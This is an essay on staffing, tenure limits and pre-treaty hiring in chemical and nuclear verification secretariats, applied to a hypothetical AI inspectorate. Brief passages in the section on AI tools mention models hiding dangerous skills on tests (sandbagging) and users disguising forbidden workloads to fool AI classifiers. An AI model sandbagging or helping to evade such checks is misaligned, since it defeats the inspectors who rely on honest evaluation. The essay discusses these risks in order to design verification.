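# Staffing, Secondment and Tenure Limits in Verification Secretariats and a Future AI Inspectorate

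## What verification secretariats do and who works in them

A verification secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty organisation that collects declarations from member states, carries out inspections and reports its findings to those states. The best-known ones check compliance with treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A treaty gives their inspectors the right to enter a site, but what they learn there depends on whether anyone on the team has run a plant of that kind and whether anyone remembers what the last team saw. The rules on who may serve, for how long and on whose payroll therefore affect whether a treaty works.

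Proposals for an international agreement to limit or regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI) eventually raise the same questions about staffing rules, because somebody would have to check compliance. An AI inspectorate, an international body that would verify such an agreement, is still hypothetical, so its staffing has yet to be designed. The older verification secretariats offer the longest record to learn from.

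### One inspection from start to finish

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most of its inspections take place at ordinary factories. For example, a plant that makes a paint ingredient may handle none of the chemicals on the Convention's three lists, or schedules, but it makes organic chemicals in bulk, and its reactors could in principle make something more dangerous. The OPCW classes such a site as an "other chemical production facility".

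Verification begins at the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, where declarations staff check each member state's annual declaration of its plants for gaps and contradictions. Their colleagues choose the sites to visit, partly by random draw, and put together a team. The Convention's Verification Annex requires them to notify the host government at least 120 hours before the team arrives and to name the inspectors. The government has already seen those names, because it may object in advance to anyone on the OPCW's list of inspectors.

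At the plant, managers brief the team, and the team leader agrees on an inspection plan with them and the government's escorts. A chemical production technologist, usually someone with years in industry, walks the production line and compares the reactors, pipework and storage tanks with the declaration. The team also reviews production records if the host agrees, and an analytical chemist handles any samples. The inspectors look above all for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents and mustard gas. They have 24 hours for the inspection unless both sides agree to extend it.

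Before leaving, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the hosts. It has ten days to write a factual report, and the government can attach comments. The report and any comments must reach the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, within thirty days. If something still looks wrong, the Director-General asks the government to explain. If the government does not give a good answer, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. Governments decide whether the facts the inspectors establish amount to a breach.

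The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them in industry. It also reported the number of inspector-days, where one inspector-day is one inspector working for one day. The last column below gives the number of inspector-days per inspection.

| Type of site or task | Inspections | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 |
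| Schedule 3 plants | 10 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Schedule 2 plants | 42 | 755 | 18.0 |
| Schedule 1 facilities | 11 | 229 | 20.8 |
| Chemical weapons sites | 29 | 487 | 16.8 |
| Non-routine missions | none counted | 820 | – |

A site like the paint plant takes about eight inspector-days, equivalent to four people working for two days, and a Schedule 2 plant takes more than twice that. The number of sites is therefore a poor guide to how many inspectors an organisation needs. Non-routine missions make it even less reliable, because they took 23 per cent of all inspector-days in 2024 but added no inspections to the total.

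Such missions also call for different skills. To prepare for investigations of alleged chemical attacks, the OPCW trained its people that year to interview witnesses, document a scene and manage evidence, which engineers don't learn by running a reactor. The mix of work also keeps changing. Until July 2023, when the last declared stockpile was destroyed, inspectors also had to watch the destruction of declared chemical weapons, more than 70,000 tonnes of agent in all. Much of the demand for munitions specialists ended with that work.

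### Three organisations

The OPCW opened in 1997, when the Convention entered into force. It has 193 member states and about 500 staff. It is a non-career organisation, which means its rules limit how long staff can serve and exclude permanent posts. Most of its Professional staff must leave after seven years.

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, is the closest precedent for what an AI agreement would need first. A preparatory commission is a temporary organisation that a treaty's signatories set up to build its institutions before the treaty enters into force. This one was set up in 1996 and still exists thirty years later, because the test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

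The CTBTO says its Provisional Technical Secretariat has about 300 staff from over 90 countries. They run a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion, so the secretariat recruits seismologists, radionuclide experts, data analysts and software developers. It cannot carry out on-site inspections until the test-ban treaty enters into force. An interim AI body, meaning an AI inspectorate that operates provisionally before its treaty is in force, could end up in the same position. Its founders would be unwise to assume that provisional staff rules will be short-lived.

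The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna, was founded in 1957 and is much larger, with about 2,500 staff. Only its Department of Safeguards, where a few hundred inspectors work, is a verification secretariat. It checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The 2,500 also include staff in other departments who work on reactor safety, nuclear medicine and other subjects.

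### The staffing formula

All three organisations follow nearly the same hiring rule. Article VIII, paragraph 44, of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity" the paramount consideration in employing staff, and also requires due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Both clauses repeat Article 101 of the UN Charter of 1945 almost word for word, and the IAEA's founding statute and the test-ban treaty contain similar clauses.

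The Convention adds that only citizens of member states may serve and that the staff must be no larger than the work demands. The OPCW's (2018) Staff Regulations restate the formula, extend it to transfers and promotions, and add gender balance as a consideration. They also apply the citizenship rule to people on special services agreements, so a citizen of a non-member state cannot be hired as a contractor under one.

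Merit is "paramount" and geography is given only "due regard", so under the text a plainly better candidate should be hired regardless of nationality. Suppose the OPCW needs an analytical chemist and two people reach the final round. The stronger candidate comes from a country that already has a dozen nationals on the staff, and the weaker one from a country that has none. Under this wording, the stronger candidate gets the job. If the two are about equal, the choice may depend on geography.

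Selection panels seldom get such a clear ranking, though. One candidate may have more laboratory experience, while the other speaks Arabic and has worked in a plant. The panel has to decide what competence means for the post, and a government that wants its own national appointed can argue for whichever definition favours that candidate. Much of the conflict between the two aims is likely to take the form of arguments about what competence means, and outsiders will have trouble seeing it.

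Recruiting inspectors from many countries also has a practical benefit. Governments act on what inspectors report, and a state can easily dismiss an accusation as biased if the whole team comes from rival countries. A geographically mixed team makes the finding harder to dismiss.

The Convention's two additions, a small staff and a citizenship rule, make the choice harder. A small staff leaves few posts to share among 193 states, and there may be only a handful in a narrow specialty. The citizenship rule excludes some people regardless of merit, and how many depends on which states have joined. The CTBTO, the test-ban body, has a looser rule. It accepts nationals of any state that has signed its treaty, ratified or not, so Americans and Chinese can work there. If an interim AI body copied the OPCW's rule, and a leading AI state had signed but not yet ratified its treaty, the body could not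 hire that state's nationals and would lose a large part of the expertise it most needs.

### Grades, contracts and the duty to take no instructions

Professional staff, including inspectors, are internationally recruited specialists and managers graded P-1 to P-5, with directors (D-1 and D-2) above them. At the CTBTO, a Professional post requires knowledge at the level of a first university degree. General Service staff, mostly recruited locally, do administrative and technical support work, and their posts do not require a degree.

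The OPCW sets pay by grade, using the salary levels of the UN common system, the pay and allowance scales shared by the UN and many related organisations. The Director-General therefore cannot simply offer a scarce specialist more. Raising the post's grade is also difficult because the OPCW regulations require the Executive Council's approval, although the Director-General may lower the grade of most posts alone. An AI body with the same rule would have to ask its member governments each time it found that it had graded an engineering post too low.

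Nobody at the OPCW has a permanent contract. New staff usually receive a fixed-term contract of no more than three years and serve the first six months on probation. Contracts can be extended, but under Regulation 4.4 extensions become "progressively more difficult", and each depends on the person's performance and on whether the organisation still needs their particular skill.

The CTBTO also makes short-term appointments of up to 729 days and engages consultants for at most 130 working days in total. Governments may provide it with cost-free experts, whose costs they cover themselves. The type of contract affects duties as well as pay, because staff regulations bind only staff, and consultants at the CTBTO do not count as staff. An organisation that relies heavily on consultants therefore has to write the same duties into their contracts.

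Independence is the most important of those duties. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. The OPCW has the same rule, and all its staff swear or affirm that they will follow it. They must promptly tell the Director-General if a government or other outsider tries to compromise their loyalty to the organisation. They may accept pay, gifts or honours from a government only with the Director-General's approval, which the regulations reserve for exceptional cases. They must also keep what they learn on the job confidential, even after they leave.

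Short contracts undermine the oath to some extent. A chemist with a three-year appointment and no expectation of renewal will soon need another job, quite possibly with the ministry or company she came from. Even if she keeps her promise to the letter, knowing who is likely to employ her next may influence her work.

### Where things stand in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international AI verification body is known to exist, nor is any agreement to create one. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its members assess research and do not carry out inspections.

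The talks that come closest are between the United States and China. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for the technology, and the Chinese State Council calls them an AI dialogue. The White House promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

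The US and China had already held a first round of dialogue on AI. China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which gave 27 November as the date of the next one.

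On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither aim requires anyone to enter a data centre or check a declaration.

Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This sounds more like a commitment, but no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance,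 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

There are good reasons to doubt that an inspectorate will follow soon. Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-Chinese relationship could accommodate.

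The incident channel nonetheless raises the staffing question on a small scale. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to pass on. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026). If the channel takes the form Triolo describes, its staff would presumably be national officials, each answering to one government, and an international secretariat like the OPCW's would still have to recruit all its own staff.

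## Planning the posts and hiring before the treaty is in force

The founders of an AI inspectorate could not decide whom to hire until they knew what its inspectors would do. No treaty text defines that work yet, but several research groups have published proposals for verifying an AI agreement, which give a rough idea of the jobs involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of the locations of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. Six include challenge inspections, in which a state that suspects a site can ask for a visit. Three would also send inspectors into chip factories. The one proposal without on-site inspectors, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, relies on licences, reporting and controls built into the chips.

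### What inspectors would have to do

Counting chips needs the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that no chips can be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

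The number of sites inspectors must visit depends on the treaty's threshold for computing power. MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to a university department. At the other extreme, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters, and only after a phase of trial audits.

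Inspectors could not look at every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If checking each chip took two inspectors ten minutes, and each inspector spent 90 days a year in the field, one full count a year would take more than 9,000 inspectors.

Random sampling makes the work manageable. If a share *f* of a site's declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they miss the loss is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a one per cent loss, they need to check about 300 chips, whether the site holds 20,000 or 200,000. At ten minutes per chip, that takes about 12 inspector-days. Detecting a 0.1 per cent loss with the same confidence would take about 3,000 chips and 125 inspector-days. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one per cent is 1,000 chips, more than 60 times what MIRI's draft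 would let anyone keep unmonitored. A treaty that strict would need cameras and seals as well as sampling.

Inspectors must also check that the hardware is what the owner says it is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes three uses for physical inspections. Inspectors would first confirm that all the hardware in a data centre complies, then return to check small parts of it after maintenance or a challenge. They would also make random visits if some checks on what the chips are doing can only be done on site.

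Some of this work is closer to laboratory research than to inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved engineering problems, such as comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design files and building server enclosures that show any tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary site inspections as usable now, though labour-intensive. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes destroying sample hardware to test it. The scale's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

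Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, so inspectors would first have to tell training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model. They could rerun some of the owner's declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also measure the chips from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads by power consumption will be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors.

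Researchers have begun to test such methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including some taken while training was hidden inside declared inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. These methods need further development before inspectors could use them, so an inspectorate founded now would need staff who could do that work.

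Evaluating models calls for another kind of specialist. According to Scher and Thiergart, evaluators have to make sure that they are testing the right model, that neither side can steal secrets during the test, and that the test measures what it should. They might also review training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could run detection software on the data if a treaty limited the use of AI-generated text in training.

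Some inspection tasks put company secrets at greater risk than others. Harack and colleagues point out that someone walking through a data centre would see little beyond the building, the equipment and the cabling. An assessor, their term for someone who judges compliance from code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility, could learn far more. Companies are likely to resist such access. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The inspectorate would therefore need strong information security before it received its first declaration.

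Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Intelligence would stay with governments, but a secretariat could conduct interviews and receive whistleblower reports. For this work, it would need staff who know how to protect a source.

The tasks fall into nine job families:

| Job family | Main work | Likely background |
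|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspectors | Count chips, check cabling, fit seals and cameras | Data-centre operations, network engineering |
| Hardware-security inspectors | Look for tampering and hidden functions | Chip design, failure analysis |
| Workload analysts | Rerun declared jobs, interpret logs and sensor data | Large-scale machine learning, supercomputing |
| Model evaluators | Test models, review training data | AI companies, AI safety institutes |
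| Declarations analysts | Maintain the chip registry, find gaps in declarations | Auditing, customs, supply chains |
| Information-security staff | Protect states' data, vet the inspectorate's own tools | Computer security |
| Planning and training staff | Write procedures, schedule visits, teach inspectors | Other verification secretariats, armed forces |
| Legal and liaison staff | Negotiate access, conduct interviews, deal with governments | Law, diplomacy, investigation |
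| Management and administration | Hire staff, handle money, run the organisation | International organisations |

The declarations analysts would start with many chips not traced to a specific owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and could attribute the other 4.5 million only to China as a whole or to a mixed group of small and unknown owners. Governments would do most of the searching for secret data centres, since satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. The analysts would mainly reconcile factory output, sales and declarations closely enough that few chips remained unaccounted for.

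There are few estimates of how many people this would take. Harack and colleagues judge that their three kinds of inspection are feasible with "a reasonable number of inspectors". For the calculation, they refer to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit that relates the number of inspectors to the amount of hardware, the time available and the desired chance of catching a violation.

The number of inspectors needed could differ by a factor of ten or more depending on how access is defined. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. If that meant keeping two inspectors on duty day and night at each data centre, each site would need about ten people, five for each position, to cover shifts and leave. Covering 150 data centres would then take about 1,500 inspectors, while visiting the same sites once a year would take a few dozen.

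### Where AI tools could replace staff

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could do part of this work. Much of it is programming, reading logs and comparing documents, which AI systems already do well. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some big technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. An agent could write the script for a test, run it a thousand times and tabulate the results. It could also compare a state's declaration with the previous year's and list every data centre whose electricity use had risen while its chip count had not.

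Running the tests may not take much staff time. Harack and colleagues reserve the word "evaluation" for tests that can run without human input. Experts spend their time choosing what to test and interpreting the results. For example, a model may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them or because it is hiding them (sandbagging). An AI agent can suggest further tests, but a person has to decide when the evidence is good enough to put before governments.

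Scher and Thiergart consider a more ambitious use, in which an AI system trusted by both sides would examine a secret model and report only whether it complied, without any human inspector seeing the model. This would ease the worst conflict between inspection and secrecy. However, they acknowledge that it depends on AI developments that may not happen. It would also be hard to find a system that both sides trust, because the best models come from the companies and countries that the inspectorate would be checking. China would have reason to doubt an American model's findings about an American data centre, and the United States would have similar doubts about Chinese models.

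The inspected party could also try to fool the software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that users might disguise a forbidden workload as a permitted one to get it past an AI classifier, much as people now trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards. Human inspectors can be fooled too, but if every team uses the same classifier, a trick that works once will work against every team until someone notices.

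Some decisions should stay with named people even if the software becomes very good. Suppose inspectors find 400 chips missing and the host says they are away for repair. Accepting that explanation, asking for a second visit and reporting the matter to member states all have political consequences, and governments will want to question whoever decided. An inspector can answer their questions, and the head of the secretariat can dismiss her if she lied or took instructions from her government. Interviews and arguments over access at the gate also need people, because the other side is human and may be stalling.

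AI tools would reduce the need for analysts at headquarters more than the need for inspectors in the field, and they would add some work for information security staff, who would have to test them. A careful body would have AI agents and analysts process the same declarations separately for a year and compare what each missed before leaving any vacant analyst post unfilled.

### Recruiting for the Chemical Weapons Convention

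Whatever mix of posts the founders chose, they would have to fill many of them without knowing when the treaty would start, because that depends on when countries ratify it. Harack and colleagues expect that serious work on verifying rules for AI development would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. The founders would risk hiring inspectors before there was anything to inspect, or having none when the treaty took effect.

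From January 1993, the preparatory commission for the OPCW had to plan without knowing when the Chemical Weapons Convention would enter into force. The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but not before January 1995. The commission therefore split its work in two, according to its *Final Report* (1997). A core staff would prepare for as long as necessary, and the 65th ratification would release a second budget and a second set of posts for the last 180 days.

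The core staff had 123 posts, 66 of them Professional. It wrote procedures, equipped a laboratory and bought about 15,000 items of equipment. An expert group agreed on three-year contracts for future OPCW staff and approved a standard letter of appointment and a secrecy agreement for inspector trainees. This meant that much of the paperwork for hiring inspectors could be ready before anyone knew when they would start.

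Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which set the treaty's entry into force for 29 April 1997, 27 months after the earliest possible date. In the meantime the commission paid for its core staff, at 27.3 million guilders for 1995 and 24.9 million for 1996. The second budget, for the last 180 days before entry into force, was 30.4 million guilders, more than the core budget for all of 1996. If the commission had hired everyone for January 1995, it would have spent at roughly that rate through more than two years of delay.

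The last 180 days left very little time for hiring, though. The trigger allowed the secretariat to grow by 106 posts to 229, but eighteen days before the Convention entered into force, only 175 were filled. Since the core posts were full apart from temporary vacancies, about half of the new ones must have been empty. Payments were late too, and in mid-April 97 states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders, more than a third of the second budget.

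The inspectors were in addition to these posts. In January 1997, 148 trainees began a course due to end on 31 May, a month after the Convention entered into force. Even with a training scheme ready and candidates selected quickly, 180 days was too short to train them before the Convention took effect. Thirty-two trainees left after the second of three modules to prepare for their first inspections, in the United States in late June, according to the OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997).

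The OPCW also lost trainees because of their nationality. Of the 146 it counted in May, 25 came from states that had not yet ratified, so the Convention's citizenship rule barred them from appointment. The Director-General appointed 110 inspectors and 4 inspection assistants from 45 countries and kept seven more trainees on probation. The first course eventually supplied 122 inspectors and 4 assistants, according to the OPCW (1998). That is five more than were eligible in May, so at least a few of the 25 were probably appointed after their governments ratified. For the second course, the OPCW accepted only citizens of states that had ratified before training began. This avoided training people it could not appoint, but it also excluded experts whose governments were just slow to ratify.

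The second course also showed that a long list of candidates can include too few people in some specialties. The OPCW wanted at least 90 more trainees. It had a shortlist of 48 for the 39 places for chemical industry specialists, but only nine people in reserve for the 40 places for chemical weapons and munitions specialists. It also wanted ten paramedics, but none had applied. Some candidates had been waiting since 1996, and the secretariat had to ask whether they still wanted the job. The Director-General told member states that recruitment took "a considerable period of time" and asked them to circulate the vacancies. The course began in January 1998.

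High entry requirements help to explain the delay. A senior industry inspector (P-4) needed ten years of practical experience in chemical plants, and time spent in sales, business management or government administration did not count. Trainees received 75 per cent of the base salary and a daily allowance for about twenty weeks before they could get an inspector's contract. An AI inspectorate would have trouble recruiting machine-learning engineers from companies on those terms, even before they compared the permanent salaries.

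An AI body has strong reason to tie hiring to a trigger, because the commission got through a delay of more than two years without paying a hundred idle inspectors. It has much less reason to wait until the last 180 days to recruit. Hiring a large group at once also creates a later problem, because many of the contracts will end at the same time.

### The CTBTO's roster of part-time inspectors

States gave the nuclear test-ban commission (CTBTO) similar instructions in 1996. A UN General Assembly collection of the texts records that they asked it to draw up a detailed staffing pattern, assess how many people it would need, write staff rules, and recruit and train technical staff, so that the secretariat could work as soon as the treaty was in force. The treaty has never entered into force. The sensor network could operate anyway, so waiting with a small core staff would have been wasteful,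 and the CTBTO hired people to build and run the network. Full-time inspectors, however, would have had no inspections to carry out.

The CTBTO trains inspectors without employing most of them. It keeps a roster of about 170 "surrogate inspectors", according to its *On-Site Inspection Training*. Some are its own staff, and signatory states nominated the rest, who have jobs elsewhere. They stay on the roster as long as their government keeps them on it, their skills are current and they are physically fit. A real inspection would take up to 40 experts using as many as 17 techniques to search for traces of a nuclear explosion, so the roster could fill about four full-size teams.

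Inspectors take years to train. The third training cycle, which ended in 2021, took in 70 scientists from 44 countries for a planned three years, according to InDepthNews' *How to Search a 1000 km2 Area to Look for Evidence* (2019). Under the newer programme, trainees take introductory courses together and then specialise in the role they would have on a team. The shared courses give a visual observer some idea of what a radionuclide specialist needs from a site.

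Skills fade when nobody uses them, so the CTBTO also runs refresher training. *Enhancing On-Site Inspection Training through Online and Computer-Based Training*, by Gonzalez, Solomons and Wangari, describes more than 35 e-learning modules that surrogate inspectors can use from home. Before an exercise in 2024, 46 people from 26 states attended an intensive two-week course. The exercise had more than 130 participants, including the inspection team of 40 surrogate inspectors, and the organisers shipped in nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, the New Zealand news site Scoop reported. A larger exercise, with about 250 participants, was planned for Namibia in 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

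Such a roster has maintained inspection skills for almost three decades at a fraction of the cost of a standing inspectorate. It suits the test-ban treaty because inspections would be rare, taking place only after a suspicious event and a state's request. An AI inspectorate would probably visit data centres every week, which people with other jobs cannot do. Their governments can also withdraw them from the roster and so influence who inspects. An interim AI body could still use a roster to cover a delay or add staff after an incident, with full-time inspectors doing the routine work.

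### An illustrative body with 120 posts

A hypothetical example with illustrative numbers shows how these lessons fit together. An interim AI body has 120 Professional posts and 60 member states, all of which have signed its treaty. The treaty covers 150 large data centres and enters into force 180 days after enough of those states have ratified it. The founders expect to reach the required number of ratifications in month 30 and the treaty to enter into force in month 36.

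The number of inspectors needed depends on the number and length of visits. Four inspectors visit each data centre once a year for five days, which takes 20 inspector-days. They spend about 12 of those on the sample of 300 chips described above, and the rest checking cabling and records and talking with the operator. The 150 visits take 3,000 inspector-days. Another 600 allow for challenge inspections, checks after maintenance and trips to chip factories. The total of 3,600 is close to the 3,530 inspector-days that the OPCW used in 2024. At 90 field days per person, the body needs 40 inspectors.

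The other 80 posts are harder to calculate, because nobody has yet run a workload check across 150 data centres. The numbers of analysts and evaluators in the table are guesses, and the body should revise them after its first trials. The 14 declarations analysts would each cover four or five states.

| Job family | Months 1–12 | Months 13–24 | Months 25–30 | Months 31–36 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
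| Management and administration | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Information-security staff | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Legal and liaison staff | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Planning and training staff | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Declarations analysts | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Hardware-security inspectors | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Workload analysts | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Model evaluators | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Data-centre inspectors | 0 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 26 |
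| New staff in the period | 32 | 24 | 10 | 54 | 120 |
| Staff at the end of the period | 32 | 56 | 66 | 120 | – |

In its first year, the body hires people whose work others depend on. Recruiters and lawyers come first, because the body cannot hire anyone else without staff rules and contracts. Information-security staff also come early, since a network is much easier to secure before it holds any secrets. The first five hardware and workload specialists start immediately on the tools that take longest to develop. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one secure device for monitoring chips could be designed and tested in less than two years, so engineers hired in the first year could have it ready by month 36.

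In the second year the body hires the inspectors who will train the rest. It has ten by month 24, and they write the training course and test it at data centres whose owners volunteer. Baker and colleagues also recommend pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the proposed methods. The trials would show how long it takes to check 300 chips. If each chip takes thirty minutes instead of ten, the founders can still change the plan.

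Only ten new staff join in the next six months, while recruiters advertise the remaining inspectors' posts, interview candidates and draw up a reserve list for each specialism. The lists are separate because a surplus of network engineers won't make up for a shortage of people who can examine a chip under a microscope. Candidates can include citizens of states that have signed the treaty but not ratified it, as long as recruiters tell them by letter whether they can start before their government ratifies.

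By month 30 the body has 66 people in post, the same as the number of Professional staff in the chemical weapons commission's core. It sends the remaining offers when the last necessary ratification arrives. If new inspectors need about three months to leave their employers and move, a twenty-week course can begin in month 34 and end in month 38, two months after the treaty takes effect. The treaty should therefore delay the first routine inspections until month 40. Until then, the ten experienced inspectors could form two small teams for urgent visits, though the course would lose its teachers during those visits.

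Suppose instead that ratification is slow and the treaty starts in month 60, two years late. If the body had hired by the calendar, all 120 people would be in post by month 36. The last 54 would wait two years to start the work they were hired for, at a cost of 108 years of salary. On three-year contracts, they would have only about seven to twelve months left when the treaty began.

With a trigger, the body doesn't hire those 54 until month 54. It still has to pay its 66 core staff for two more years, a total of 132 person-years of salary, and it will struggle to keep them all. The first three-year contracts of 56 of them would run out by month 60, so the body would have to renew or replace most of its core before the treaty began. It would do better to stagger the end dates from the outset. Good workload analysts may not want to spend a fifth year preparing for a treaty that might never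 start. Regular trial inspections would give them real problems to work on, and governments might value the results even without a treaty in force.

The reserve lists also go out of date as candidates take other jobs and fall behind on current chips. Recruiters would have to contact everyone listed at least once a year and replace those who had lost interest. A roster like the CTBTO's would reduce this risk somewhat. If each of the 60 states nominated one expert for the twenty-week course and a two-week refresher each year, the body would have people to call on when the trigger came, and could offer some of them permanent places on its teams. It should also wait for the trigger before buying most of its measuring equipment, because sensors designed for one generation of chips may not fit the servers that data centres install two years later.

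## How the OPCW's seven-year limit works

The inspectors the OPCW hired in 1997 and 1998 started work without knowing how long they could stay. Governments had agreed in 1996, before the OPCW existed, that its staff should serve for a limited time. But they didn't adopt a rule until July 1999, and didn't decide the date from which to count service until March 2003. Tatsuya Abe (2007), a former researcher at Japan's embassy in the Netherlands, reconstructed the dispute in an article for the Japanese Foreign Ministry's research journal.

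### The rule and its exceptions

The Conference of the States Parties, in which all member states sit, adopted the OPCW's Staff Regulations on 2 July 1999. Regulation 4.4 bans permanent contracts and limits total service to seven years. An inspector could reach that limit with a three-year contract and two extensions of two years each.

Staff have no right to serve the full seven years. In 2003 the Conference confirmed that the Director-General may decline to extend the contract of someone who has served less than that, and this later became important in court.

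The Director-General may exempt locally recruited General Service staff and linguists from the limit if the organisation needs them. For linguists, the Director-General must also consult member states about ways to improve the language services. Under the current OPCW regulations, exempting any other category requires a decision by the Conference. This last provision may be newer than the rest, because the Conference's tenure decisions of 2003 to 2011 mention only the first two exemptions. The Conference amended Regulation 4.4 in November 2017, according to the preface to the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* (2017).

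Directors and the Deputy Director-General have the same seven-year limit but a different contract, which lasts three years and can be extended up to four times by one year each. In the 2008 budget, 345 of the OPCW's 523 posts were Professional and 178 were General Service, so the limit applied to roughly two-thirds of the organisation.

### Why governments wanted a limit

According to Abe, member states had given three reasons for a limit by early 1999. They wanted to stop staff from abusing contract extensions, to keep the secretariat from becoming bureaucratic, and to make sure suitable people were always available. The then Director-General objected that a limit would make the OPCW less competent, that large numbers of staff would leave at once, and that recruiting and training their successors would cost more. He proposed a limit of nine years instead, served as three three-year contracts,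 with further extensions where unavoidable.

Even without the seven-year limit, the OPCW could let staff go. Extensions depend on performance and need, so the Director-General can let a contract expire when an inspector performs poorly or when a munitions specialist has no munitions left to inspect. If managers always used this power properly, the limit would remove only good inspectors whom the OPCW still needed.

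The worry about extensions has some force because managers probably don't always use their discretion properly. It is easier for a head of unit to sign an extension than to justify a refusal to a colleague who can appeal and who may have moved a family to The Hague. A government may also lobby to keep its national in a senior post. With a fixed limit, the manager has no decision to make in year seven and the government has nothing to lobby for. The benefit shrinks if the Director-General can grant exceptions, because staff and governments can then ask for them.

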